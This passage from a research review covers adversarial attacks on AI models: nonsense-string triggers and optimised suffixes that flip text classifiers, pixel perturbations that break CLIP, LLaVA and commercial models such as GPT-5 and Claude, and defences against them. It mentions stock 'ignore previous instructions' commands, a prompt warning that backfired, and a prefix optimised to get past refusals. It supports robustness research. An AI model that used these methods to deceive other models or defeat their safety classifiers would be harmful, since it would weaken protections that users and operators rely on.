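Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for why nonsense strings work. Language models represent texts with similar meanings as nearby vectors. A trigger may be a string whose vector happens to fall in the region the attacker wants, so the model processes it much like a meaningful sentence from that region. This would also explain why longer triggers are more effective, since extra tokens let the search get closer to that region.

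They tested the idea on GPT-2 with the 2019 trigger. They collected ten groups of sentences, including racist ones, harmless ones about the same ethnic groups and others about climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the 768-number vectors in the model's last layer, then used UMAP to compress these averages into fewer dimensions. The trigger landed near the racist sentences, including some that had not been used to find it, and away from the other groups. This held on average when they kept as many as 250 dimensions.

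Two other triggers, for flat-earth and anti-vaccination text, gave a weaker result. They lay close to sentences on their topic whichever side those sentences took, and GPT-2 sometimes argued against the intended view. Some closeness was to be expected because both triggers contain obvious topic words, such as "earth" and "vaccinated". Subhash and colleagues also warn that compressing the vectors can give an incomplete picture. They did not test the explanation on DistilBERT, so it remains a guess for classification, where it would imply that the vector for a nonsense string lies among those for negative reviews.

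### Models that use no task-specific training

Current language models can often classify text without fine-tuning if the user describes the task in the prompt, which researchers call zero-shot use. This removes the narrow dataset that explained the "nobody" trigger. If narrow task data were the only reason universal triggers work, they should mostly fail in zero-shot use.

The 2019 search nearly failed when Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) tested it in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*. They looked for one four-token suffix that would harm the performance of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on five tasks at once. The 2019 search lowered its score by at most about 3 points on any task in zero-shot use, so a test using only that search would have made the model look robust. Their own method lowered the score by 17 points on film reviews, 28 on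 recognising paraphrases, 16 on yes/no questions about a passage, and about 6 on each of the other two tasks.

In the new method, each position in the suffix holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. Because the probabilities can change smoothly, the attacker can adjust them with ordinary gradient steps. Random noise helps the search explore at first, and at the end the search picks the most probable token for each position. The search also corrects for the model's bias toward certain answers by subtracting the score an answer gets when there is no question. The attacker excludes answer words such as "yes" from the suffix.

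The suffix found on Qwen2-1.5B also affected two other small models, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama, but some of the results need careful interpretation. TinyLlama got only 45% of film reviews right before the attack, which is no better than guessing, so its further loss of 2 points is not meaningful. Phi-1.5 lost exactly the same amount on paraphrases, 45 points, with suffixes of four, six and ten tokens. It had probably begun to give one answer to every question, which is a cruder failure than misreading each sentence.

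Soor and colleagues conclude that including a few worked examples in the prompt partly protects a model. Their results support this for Phi-1.5 on paraphrases, where the loss disappeared. But with four examples in the prompt, the four-token suffix did more damage to Qwen2-1.5B on all five tasks, and the loss on film reviews grew from 17 points to 30.

All three models have under two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The experiment shows that broad pretraining is not enough to protect a small model, but it doesn't show whether it would protect a much larger one.

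### One suffix for many tasks

An attack on a classifier trained for one task can harm only that task, but a single phrase might spoil every task that a more general model handles. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested this possibility on Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. A developer gives Jev a question, such as "Is this news text about sports?", and the text to judge. Jev then returns a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text.

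The attackers could change only the text, and they saw nothing of the model except those probabilities. Because they had no gradients, they used an evolutionary search, which makes many random edits to a short suffix, keeps the versions that most raise the average probability of "no" across ten documents, and repeats. They ran the search separately on nine public datasets, each with its own question, covering subjects from patents to court decisions. The nine searches cost about $27 in total.

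They barred any word connected with the subject of the question so that the suffix would not change the right answer. A suffix for sports news, for example, could not mention teams or matches. They left a film-review dataset out of their totals because added text can change a review's sentiment. They attacked only documents for which the right answer was "yes" and Jev had given it a probability of at least 80%, so none of the successes came from borderline cases. They therefore did not test whether a suffix could turn a correct "no" into "yes".

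The suffixes flipped 114 of 264 answers (43%) on documents that the search had not used, while a neutral note of similar form flipped none. The suffixes' flip rate ranged from 10% on both news stories and summaries of scientific papers to 67% on patents.

One suffix, found by searching on full scientific papers with a question about computer science, worked far more widely. It flipped the answer on half of the unseen papers and, without any further searching, on 90% to 100% of the documents in each of five other datasets. One of the five uses almost the same question on paper summaries, but the other four concern sports, companies, chemistry and space. This was an extreme case, as the average across all 72 ways of taking a suffix from one dataset to another was 18%.

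On news stories, the suffix from the dedicated search flipped only 10% of answers, while the one from scientific papers flipped at least 90%. Jev was as vulnerable on news as elsewhere, and the dedicated search had failed to find a good suffix.

How strongly this result counts against the breadth hypothesis depends on how Jev was trained. Jev is a closed model, and Liu and colleagues give no information about its training data. They describe it as a kind of language model that understands ordinary text. It can also answer confidently and correctly about patents, court cases and sports news, which would be surprising if its training had been narrow. It is reasonable to count the result against the sufficiency version, though less firmly than a result from a model with documented training data. The result does not test the comparison version, because Liu and colleagues did not compare Jev with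 a more narrowly trained model.

### Was Jev following instructions?

The evidence suggests that the suffixes do not work by instructing Jev to answer "no". Five standard commands of that kind, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, flipped its answer on none of the 264 documents. The successful suffixes contain no request for a particular answer. Most are garbled text that resembles a question about whether the negative answer is right.

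Liu and colleagues then altered the suffixes. In a new run, the originals flipped the answer on 46% of the documents. Shuffling the words or removing the word for the negative answer reduced this to zero, and replacing that word with its opposite reduced it to 3%. The effect evidently depends on certain words in a certain order, much as the effect of "nobody" on the SNLI classifiers depended on a learned association. The SNLI association came from one dataset that anyone could inspect, while the source of Jev's is unknown.

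In the same request, Jev also answered each question in a second format, choosing between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true. On five of the datasets, all 150 answers in this format stayed correct with the suffixes in place. Jev could therefore still do the task, and the failure was specific to the first format. But a separate search targeting the second format also succeeded, flipping the answers for 22 of 60 documents on two datasets while changing only two answers in the first format.

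A warning in the developer's question told Jev to treat the text as untrusted and to ignore any requests inside it. On four datasets, the warning cut the number of flipped documents from 42 to 7. On the other five, it increased the number, and nearly every document flipped. The warning contained some of the words that the suffixes rely on. When the researchers removed one such word from the suffixes for patents, companies and paper summaries, the suffixes stopped working with the plain question but still flipped 76 of 90 documents with the warning.

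## How do small image changes break CLIP and the models built on it?

CLIP handles natural distribution shifts well, but the coverage version of the breadth hypothesis predicts that computed pixel changes will still fool it. As predicted, CLIP has almost no resistance to an attacker who has its weights. Some defences help, and comparing them shows where their robustness comes from.

### How CLIP chooses a label

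CLIP classifies photos zero-shot, by picking the label whose vector is closest to the photo's. Users usually put each label into a template, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths:

sᵢ = f(x) · tᵢ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖tᵢ‖)

Here f(x) is the image encoder's vector for the photo x, and tᵢ is the text encoder's vector for label i. The label vectors don't depend on the photo, so an attacker who can change only the photo has to move f(x) until it is closest to a wrong label's vector. A small move may be enough. For example, if a cat photo has a similarity of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog", lowering the first by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 changes the predicted label to "dog".

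### Finding a harmful change

The usual gradient attack on images is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps and ∇J is the gradient of the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves by the full step size α, up or down. The projection Π is the clipping step, which also keeps every value within the range that an image can store.

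With a budget of 4/255, for example, a value of 120 must stay between 116 and 124. If the step size is 1/255, four upward steps take it to 124, and the projection cancels a fifth step. The limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 1.6% of the full range.

### Why tiny changes add up

A numerical example illustrates Goodfellow and colleagues' point that small changes add up. A photo at CLIP's usual size of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Imagine a classifier much simpler than CLIP that multiplies each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a cat photo has a total of 1.5.

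With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.0157, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0000157, but all 150,528 together lower it by 2.36, to −0.86, which means "dog". If the attacker instead moved each value up or down at random by the same amount, the effects would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically shift by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less.

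CLIP is not linear, but over very short distances its output changes roughly as the gradient predicts, and PGD recalculates the gradient at every step. The example therefore suggests that CLIP should tolerate random noise but fail under a much fainter change designed to fool it. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) measured both effects on sixteen datasets, including pets, aircraft and satellite images. CLIP's average accuracy was 61.5% on the original images and 61.6% after random noise of up to 4/255. Ten steps of PGD cut it to 2.7% with changes of up to 1/255 and to 0.09% with changes of up to 4/255.

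Larger versions of CLIP do no better against these attacks. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked three versions on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for all three, from 76.4% for the smallest and from 77.2% and 77.8% for the two larger ones.

These results are strong evidence against the sufficiency version of the breadth hypothesis, at least for attackers who have the model's weights. CLIP was trained on very broad data, yet the attack takes little compute and works on nearly every image. The results do not test the comparison version, because that would require similar attacks on classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

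### When CLIP is the eye of a language model

Many models that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder to process them. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, a small network converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model Vicuna uses for words, and Vicuna processes them together with the user's question. An attacker can calculate gradients through the whole chain, from the answer back to the pixels, and use them to search for the image change that makes the correct answer least probable.

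Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, did this with 500 photos from COCO, a collection with human-written captions. They scored LLaVA's captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches the human ones and can exceed 100. After 100 steps with a budget of 4/255, the score fell from 121.3 to 12.9. They ran a stronger attack, which aimed at several of the human captions and then attacked the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision. With a budget of 8/255, it lowered the score to 1.6. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photos, the same attack cut accuracy from 75.5% to zero. When the attacker chose a false caption and ran 10,000 steps, LLaVA produced it almost every time.

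Fox and colleagues found a much smaller effect on VQAv2. They attacked a larger LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, and its accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 79.0% with a budget of 8/255. The drop was probably small because the test was weak. They ran the attack for between 5 and 30 steps, depending on the budget, and marked LLaVA's answer as correct if it contained a correct answer or was part of one. Even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the photo with any image, LLaVA still scored 51.4%.

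Their other model, Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 33.0% under attack with a budget of 8/255 and 36.2% with 16/255. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so a thorough search should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama's more elaborate connection between image and text, or its larger training set, may have made it more robust than LLaVA. Their attack was too weak to support that, and Llama's accuracy before the attack was 42.8%, far below the 75.2% that Meta reports.

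Most of LLaVA's weakness to image attacks seems to come from its CLIP image encoder. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Its average caption score on unaltered photos fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was still zero. The language model evidently could not learn to compensate for an encoder that an attacker could control so easily.

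### One pattern for many images and models

All these attacks compute a new change for every image and need the victim's weights. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, removed both requirements. They searched for a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that they could add to any photo, and tested it on models that had played no part in the search. They chose δ to minimise

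E_x [ (1/k) Σᵢ sim( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) ) ]

with a budget of 12/255. Here sim is cosine similarity, f₁ to fₖ are the image encoders of k surrogate models, and E_x is the average over ImageNet photos. The pattern therefore moves each photo's vector as far as possible from its original direction. The search needs no labels or captions, which makes it easy to combine encoders of different sizes and designs.

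The surrogates came from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP-style encoders. Using all of them at every step would be slow, so the search used only a quarter of the pool at a time. It picked the encoders with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of how similar the original and altered photos still look to encoder i, nᵢ is the number of times the search has used that encoder, and n is the total number of selections. The first term favours encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried.

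Huang and colleagues define success as the share of the original score that the attack removes. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. The table shows their results for different numbers of surrogates. Like LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 are language models with a CLIP-style image encoder.

| Task and victim | 1 surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 |
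|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, average of nine CLIP models on eight datasets | 48.4% | 69.2% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| COCO captions, BLIP2 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| COCO captions, OpenFlamingo | 34.1% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| COCO captions, LLaVA | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Questions from OK-VQA, LLaVA | 17.8% | 23.5% | 30.2% | 31.5% |
| Questions from VizWiz, MiniGPT-4 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

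The best earlier universal attack had an average success rate of 51.6% on the classification task. With the pool of 64, the success rate on that task ranged from 57.1% on STL-10, a set of everyday objects and animals, to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures. The pattern also cut the models' score for finding the right caption for a photo by 71.8%.

Success against language models varied much more. LLaVA lost 29.6% of its caption score, whereas the white-box attack by Malik and colleagues removed 89% with a third of the budget. MiniGPT-4's score barely fell on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos. An attacker without the target model's weights can therefore do real damage, but far less reliably than one who has them.

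The size of the surrogate pool seems to matter more than the rule for choosing surrogates, although Huang and colleagues credit the rule with much of their success. With 16 encoders, choosing at random gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% using the rule. A single surrogate gave 48.4%.

One pattern harmed most of the surrogate and victim models, even though they differed in design and had been trained on several different web collections. This suggests that varied data may not remove such weaknesses. To people, many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of text, while CLIP models associate them with unrelated things, including cheese. Encoders trained on aerial images produced patterns that resemble aerial images, which suggests that the attack exploits features the models learn from their data. Models trained on similar web images may share many of these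 features.

The search often selected large encoders trained on very large datasets, which suggests that they were harder to fool. This gives some support to the comparison version, but these encoders also differed from the others in size and design, so the result cannot show that broader data made them harder to fool.

### Training CLIP on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on images that an attack has just altered, and the attack adapts as the model changes. Two methods are common. TeCoA trains the image encoder to match each attacked image to the text of its correct label. FARE uses no labels. It trains a new encoder g to give the attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder g₀ gives the unaltered one, by minimising

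max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ g₀(x) − g(x + δ) ‖²

for each training image x. Because the new encoder's vectors stay close to the old ones, a developer can put it into a model such as LLaVA in place of the original.

TeCoA makes CLIP more robust to attack but less accurate on unaltered images from datasets it wasn't fine-tuned on. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on sixteen other datasets. With a budget of 1/255, TeCoA raised average accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 26.5%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.5% to 40.3%. On photos of food it fell from 83.9% to 30.0%, while on TinyImageNet itself it rose from 57.6% to 70.9%. FARE kept average accuracy on unaltered images at 51.0%, but reached only 20.0% under attack.

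FARE looks much better in the tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. It raised ImageNet accuracy under attacks with a budget of 2/255 from 0.0% to 47.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 76.4% to 74.7%. That encoder was larger and had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which was also the test dataset, and this probably explains much of the difference.

FARE also helps LLaVA. Malik and colleagues found that it raised the model's COCO caption score under attacks with a budget of 4/255 from 12.9 to 67.2, but lowered the score on unaltered photos from 121.3 to 108.7. Their strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, still cut the score with FARE to 17.9.

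Training on one kind of attack gives limited protection against others. Huang and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders were more vulnerable to adversarial patches, which alter part of an image with no strict limit on how much, than to attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. CLIP's text encoder is also vulnerable. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to sort news articles by topic, changing one character per article cut accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%.

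The researchers therefore applied FARE's idea to text in a method called LEAF. For each training caption, LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions, picks the position where the space shifts the caption's vector most, and then tries 50 random characters there. The text encoder learns to give the altered caption nearly the same vector as the original. During training, the researchers barred changes that created new English words, since those words could alter the caption's meaning.

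LEAF raised accuracy on the altered news texts to 60.1%, but accuracy on attacked images stayed at 0.0%. A CLIP model with a FARE image encoder and a LEAF text encoder scored 46.0% on attacked images and 63.2% on altered texts. The researchers did not test an attacker who changes the image and text at once.

### Repairing images when they arrive

Other defences try to undo the attack on each incoming image, without changing CLIP's training. Xing and colleagues noticed that a little random noise moves the vector of an attacked image less than that of an ordinary one. Their defence adds such noise to each image. If the vector moves unusually little, the defence takes a few gradient steps to push it away from its current position, without needing the correct label.

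This raised average accuracy under attack to 39.2% with a budget of 1/255 and 20.6% with 4/255, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 2 to 6 points. These figures are for an attacker who knows CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include the defence in the gradient calculation, but did not measure the result.

A later test suggests the defence is fragile. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the defence against AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, with a budget of 4/255. Average accuracy was 0.6% or lower in each of their four groups of datasets.

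Their own defence alters one layer of CLIP so that the typical effect of an attack produces a strong internal signal. When the signal passes a threshold, the defence tries to repair the image. On ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 39.6%. An adaptive attack that also tried to keep the signal weak reduced accuracy to 27.2%. That attack took only ten steps and did not include the repair stage in its calculations, so a more thorough attack might reduce accuracy further.

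Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, note that test-time defences often fail against adaptive attacks. Their method removes the parts of an image's vector that have no counterpart in the label vectors, then compares several crops of the image with several descriptions of each label. It raised ImageNet accuracy under an ordinary, non-adaptive PGD attack from 1.1% to 50.0%.

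Even simple random noise can help protect LLaVA. When Malik and colleagues added strong noise to each photo before LLaVA processed it, scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. The noise still helped against an attacker who accounted for it by averaging over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive attacker. In Xing and colleagues' tests, weaker noise barely helped CLIP, which fits their observation that attacks on images withstand small disturbances but not larger ones.

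Adversarial fine-tuning has a practical advantage here because its protection is in the model's weights. A white-box attack on the final model therefore already takes the defence into account, and the attacker has no separate repair step to learn about and bypass. A stronger search may still lower the scores, as it did for FARE.

### Does the robustness come from breadth or from training on attacks?

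Malik and colleagues put several image encoders into LLaVA, and their results help separate the two explanations. The table gives COCO caption scores, with the share of each model's original score in brackets. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same design and size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, but its developers applied adversarial attacks to the web images throughout pretraining.

| Image encoder | Training images | Unaltered photos | Attack at 4/255 | Strongest attack at 8/255 |
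|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Web images, no attacks | 121.3 | 12.9 (11%) | 1.6 (1%) |
| ViT-B/16 | Attacked ImageNet photos only | 77.3 | 53.5 (69%) | 11.3 (15%) |
| FARE | Web images, then attacked ImageNet photos | 108.7 | 67.2 (62%) | 17.9 (16%) |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Attacked web images | 120.3 | 102.3 (85%) | 53.1 (44%) |

Training on attacked images makes the largest difference to robustness. CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L both learned from web images and do about equally well on unaltered photos, but only AdvXLCLIP-L, which was also trained on attacked images, keeps most of its score under the weaker attack.

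Broad pretraining without adversarial examples seems to improve performance but add little robustness. FARE started from CLIP's web training and ViT-B/16 did not. FARE scores higher in every column, but the two models keep similar shares of their original scores under attack. This comparison is rough because ViT-B/16 is a smaller network and FARE is also trained to match CLIP's original vectors.

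Training on broad data does appear to help when the data include attacks. AdvXLCLIP-L keeps much more of its score than either encoder trained against attacks only on ImageNet. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H allows a closer comparison, because one version was trained further on attacked photos from ImageNet, a narrower dataset. The original scored 122.7 on unaltered photos and 57.2 under the strongest attack, and the further training lowered these scores to 106.3 and 43.9.

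These results fit the coverage version fairly well. Adding attacks to web-scale training removes much of CLIP's weakness, more than adding them to training on a narrower set of photos does. But AdvXLCLIP-L still loses more than half of its caption score under the strongest attack, so even very broad training on attacks does not make a model robust.

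## Do adversarial images still fool the commercial models of 2025 and 2026?

Adversarial images still often fool commercial models, though less reliably than the highest published success rates suggest. Companies don't release the weights of models such as GPT-5, so researchers alter a photo until it fools several open image encoders, then send it to the commercial model. In studies from autumn 2026, success rates for the newest attacks ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the model, the size of the change to the photo and how the researchers scored the answers.

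### Attacking a model that nobody outside can inspect

The attacker starts with a source photo x, perhaps of a dog, and a target photo x_t, perhaps of sewing tools. The aim is to make the model describe the dog as sewing tools. Using gradients from M open encoders, E₁ to E_M, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ sim( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_t) )

where sim measures how similar two vectors are. Unlike X-Transfer, which used one pattern for every photo, these attacks compute a new pattern each time and move the photo towards a chosen meaning, which is harder. Using several encoders makes it less likely that the pattern exploits a quirk of only one.

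*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why this works. Closed models may inherit the weaknesses of a pretrained image encoder, as LLaVA inherits CLIP's. If encoders trained on similar images learn similar features, a change that moves the features of a dog image towards those of sewing tools in one encoder should do much the same in another.

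In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in open models. They compared how CLIP encoders and the image encoders of two open vision-language models arrange the same 1,000 images relative to one another. The arrangements were similar in the later layers, and sometimes matched more closely just before the final layer than at it. Their attack, O-Attack, therefore uses several late layers instead of only the last one. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison on closed models, so the main evidence that those models share these features is that the attacks work on them.

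### What the autumn 2026 attacks achieved

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested an attack called VISTA on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA first covers parts of the source photo with grey squares and queries a model to estimate which regions matter most to its description. It then concentrates its changes on those regions. One version queries the model under attack 121 times per image, at a cost of about 15 to 21 cents. The other queries Qwen3-VL, an open model, and doesn't query the model under attack until the final test.

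With a budget of 16/255, the version that queries the victim succeeded on 97% of images for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini and 70% for Claude. The version without queries reached 93%, 81% and 64%. The headline figures of "up to" 97% and 93% are for GPT-5 alone, and the averages are 84% and 79%. Each rate comes from only 100 pairs of photos, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 70%, for example, runs from 60% to 78%.

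VISTA's advantage over earlier methods is clear only on Claude. The older M-Attack succeeded on 96% of images against GPT-5 and 81% against Gemini, but only 9% against Claude.

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on a larger scale, with 1,000 pairs of photos and 24 models. It averaged 77.1% on ten models that they class as frontier commercial systems, from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok. Some of the ten are small, fast versions, including the Gemini model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The attack used three CLIP encoders, needed no queries to the victim model and took about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. On six of the models, it averaged 81.4% with all three encoders and still averaged between 60.0% and 74.9% with only one or two.

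The two studies got different results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues also ran M-Attack on it, with the same budget and number of steps, but the attack succeeded on 42.8% of images, compared with 9% in the other study. Their scoring was stricter, which should have made the figure lower. The difference may come from the choice of encoders or from how each team prepared the images. A gap this large for the same attack on the same model means that success rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

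### What counts as success?

In both studies, the main success rate measures whether the victim model describes the altered photo and the target photo similarly, not whether its description of the altered photo is wrong. Another language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold. Nie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set it at 0.3.

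Nie and colleagues told their judge to give a score between 0.3 and 0.5 when the descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar, and between 0.5 and 0.7 when they have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack some details. If VISTA's judge used a similar scale, some of VISTA's successes were only loose matches. The table shows how much the threshold and the budget affect the results for the version of VISTA that queries the victim.

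| Budget | Score needed | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 16/255 | 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

At the threshold that Nie and colleagues use, VISTA's average falls from 84% to 53%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.7, which makes it easier to see how much the results depend on the threshold.

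Even with the low threshold, the judge counted about as many matches as human readers did. Three people read 300 of the models' descriptions without seeing the judge's decisions, and their majority vote counted 77.7% as matching the target, compared with the judge's 79.3%. Chance matches also seem rare, since AttackVLM, a weak older attack, scored at most 4% in the same test. But many of the matches were partial. GPT-4o checked each description for three keywords from the target, and 91% of GPT-5's descriptions mentioned or implied at least one of them, but only 22% included all three.

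A description can also match the target and still contain part of the original photo. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to make models see sheep, several models reported sheep inside a Yamaha vehicle, and some called the image surreal or manipulated. The scoring can also undercount failures, because a model that describes neither the original photo nor the target has failed at its task, but the attack doesn't count as a success. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which a judge checks the attacked model's answer against the original photo.

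### Tests with a right answer

The best evidence of a capability attack comes from a smaller experiment by Nie and colleagues. They altered 300 photos from VQAv2 and asked six commercial models factual questions about them. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, with GPT-5.4 falling from 69.6% to 21.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 45.2% to 7.4%. The low starting scores may partly reflect the marking, which compares the model's wording with short human answers. The marking doesn't use a similarity threshold, so a lenient threshold can't explain the large drop.

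The attack also made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 worse at identifying unsafe images, such as violent ones. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Although the subject is harmful content, this is a capability attack rather than a jailbreak, because the models misclassified the images.

Replacing the whole scene may be less useful against a robot or a car, because its control system may reject a picture that doesn't fit its task. *ADVEDM* (2025) therefore tries to add or remove one object without changing the rest of the scene. On five open models, it removed the chosen object in 76.8% of cases, while about two-thirds of the other content survived. The attacker needed the target model's own image encoder, so we can infer little from this result about closed models.

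### Can people see the change?

A budget of 16/255 is twice the typical budget for image attacks and 16 times the 1/255 that was enough to break CLIP when attackers had access to its weights. Attackers without that access evidently need much larger changes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe their altered photos as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they support this with numerical measures of distortion, not a test on viewers. They report a typical change of about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. A careful viewer might well notice some grain in a smooth area such as the sky.

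The pattern can also resemble the target. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's changes, they found recognisable outlines of objects from the target photo. A model that mentions sheep may therefore be detecting a faint trace of sheep in the image. It still makes a serious mistake if it ignores the motorboat that any person would see, but that mistake differs from being fooled by a pattern that means nothing to people.

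Smaller budgets reduce both concerns but also lower the success rates. At 8/255, O-Attack's success rate averaged 47.7% across six commercial models. It succeeded on 40% of images for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas VISTA succeeded on only 5% at the same budget, even with looser scoring. VISTA's low figure is therefore poor evidence that Claude resists small changes.

### Do simple defences help?

JPEG compression and resizing barely weaken VISTA, but stronger disturbances weaken it more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested these defences on 50 images, with the same threshold of 0.3. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded on 94% of the images without a defence, 90% to 96% with JPEG compression, and 94% to 96% with resizing. Random noise reduced the rate to 68%, a median filter to 64%, and averaging neighbouring pixels to 56%.

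These defences also blur or degrade ordinary photos, and an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often than 56% of the time.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images by hand through the three companies' ordinary websites and reported a 92% success rate, so whatever processing the websites apply does not stop the attack. Oddly, this rate is higher than the 79% average in the main test of the same version. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't describe the 100 images as a random sample, so the selection may have favoured the attack.

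### Are newer models harder to fool?

Companies have released several generations of models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested three of the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Existing attacks start from random noise and improve it over hundreds of steps. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network on 50,400 pairs of photos to produce a better starting pattern, which raised the success rate of the strongest existing attack on these three models by 4.4 percentage points. The gain shows that the models can still be fooled, but not how often.

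The method also reduces the number of steps an attack needs. On six open models, attacks succeeded 63.4% of the time with 50 steps from the learned starting pattern, compared with 61.6% with 300 steps from random noise.

Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both photos and their captions, then asked models whether the two matched. Its attack succeeded on about 72% of pairs for the small GPT-4.1 models, Nano and Mini, but on 34.6% for GPT-5 Nano and 49.5% for GPT-5 Mini. One weakness of this test is that an altered caption may no longer fit the photo, which would make "no match" the right answer. The improvement may also be limited to this attack, which relied on a single older surrogate model.

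### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks that alter a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks that alter its internal representations usually can't unless the models represent things in similar ways.

For example, suppose one network represents a photo as the pair (3, 2) and outputs the first number, while another represents it as (2, 3) and outputs the second. Both output 3. If the two networks give the same output for every photo, any change to the photo affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker subtracts 4 from the first internal number in each network, the first network's output falls to −1 and the second's stays at 3.

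Gupta and colleagues extend this to two networks whose H internal numbers differ by a random rotation. An attack designed for the first network's internal numbers is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way, and its effect is typically 1/√H as large. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1/64. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ in more complicated ways.

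Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to the input image transferred between the classifiers, but changes to the inner layers mostly did not. In language models, they optimised a prefix of 80 internal vectors to get past refusals. The prefix rarely worked on independently developed models, but it often worked on versions fine-tuned from the same original, whose internal representations were almost identical.

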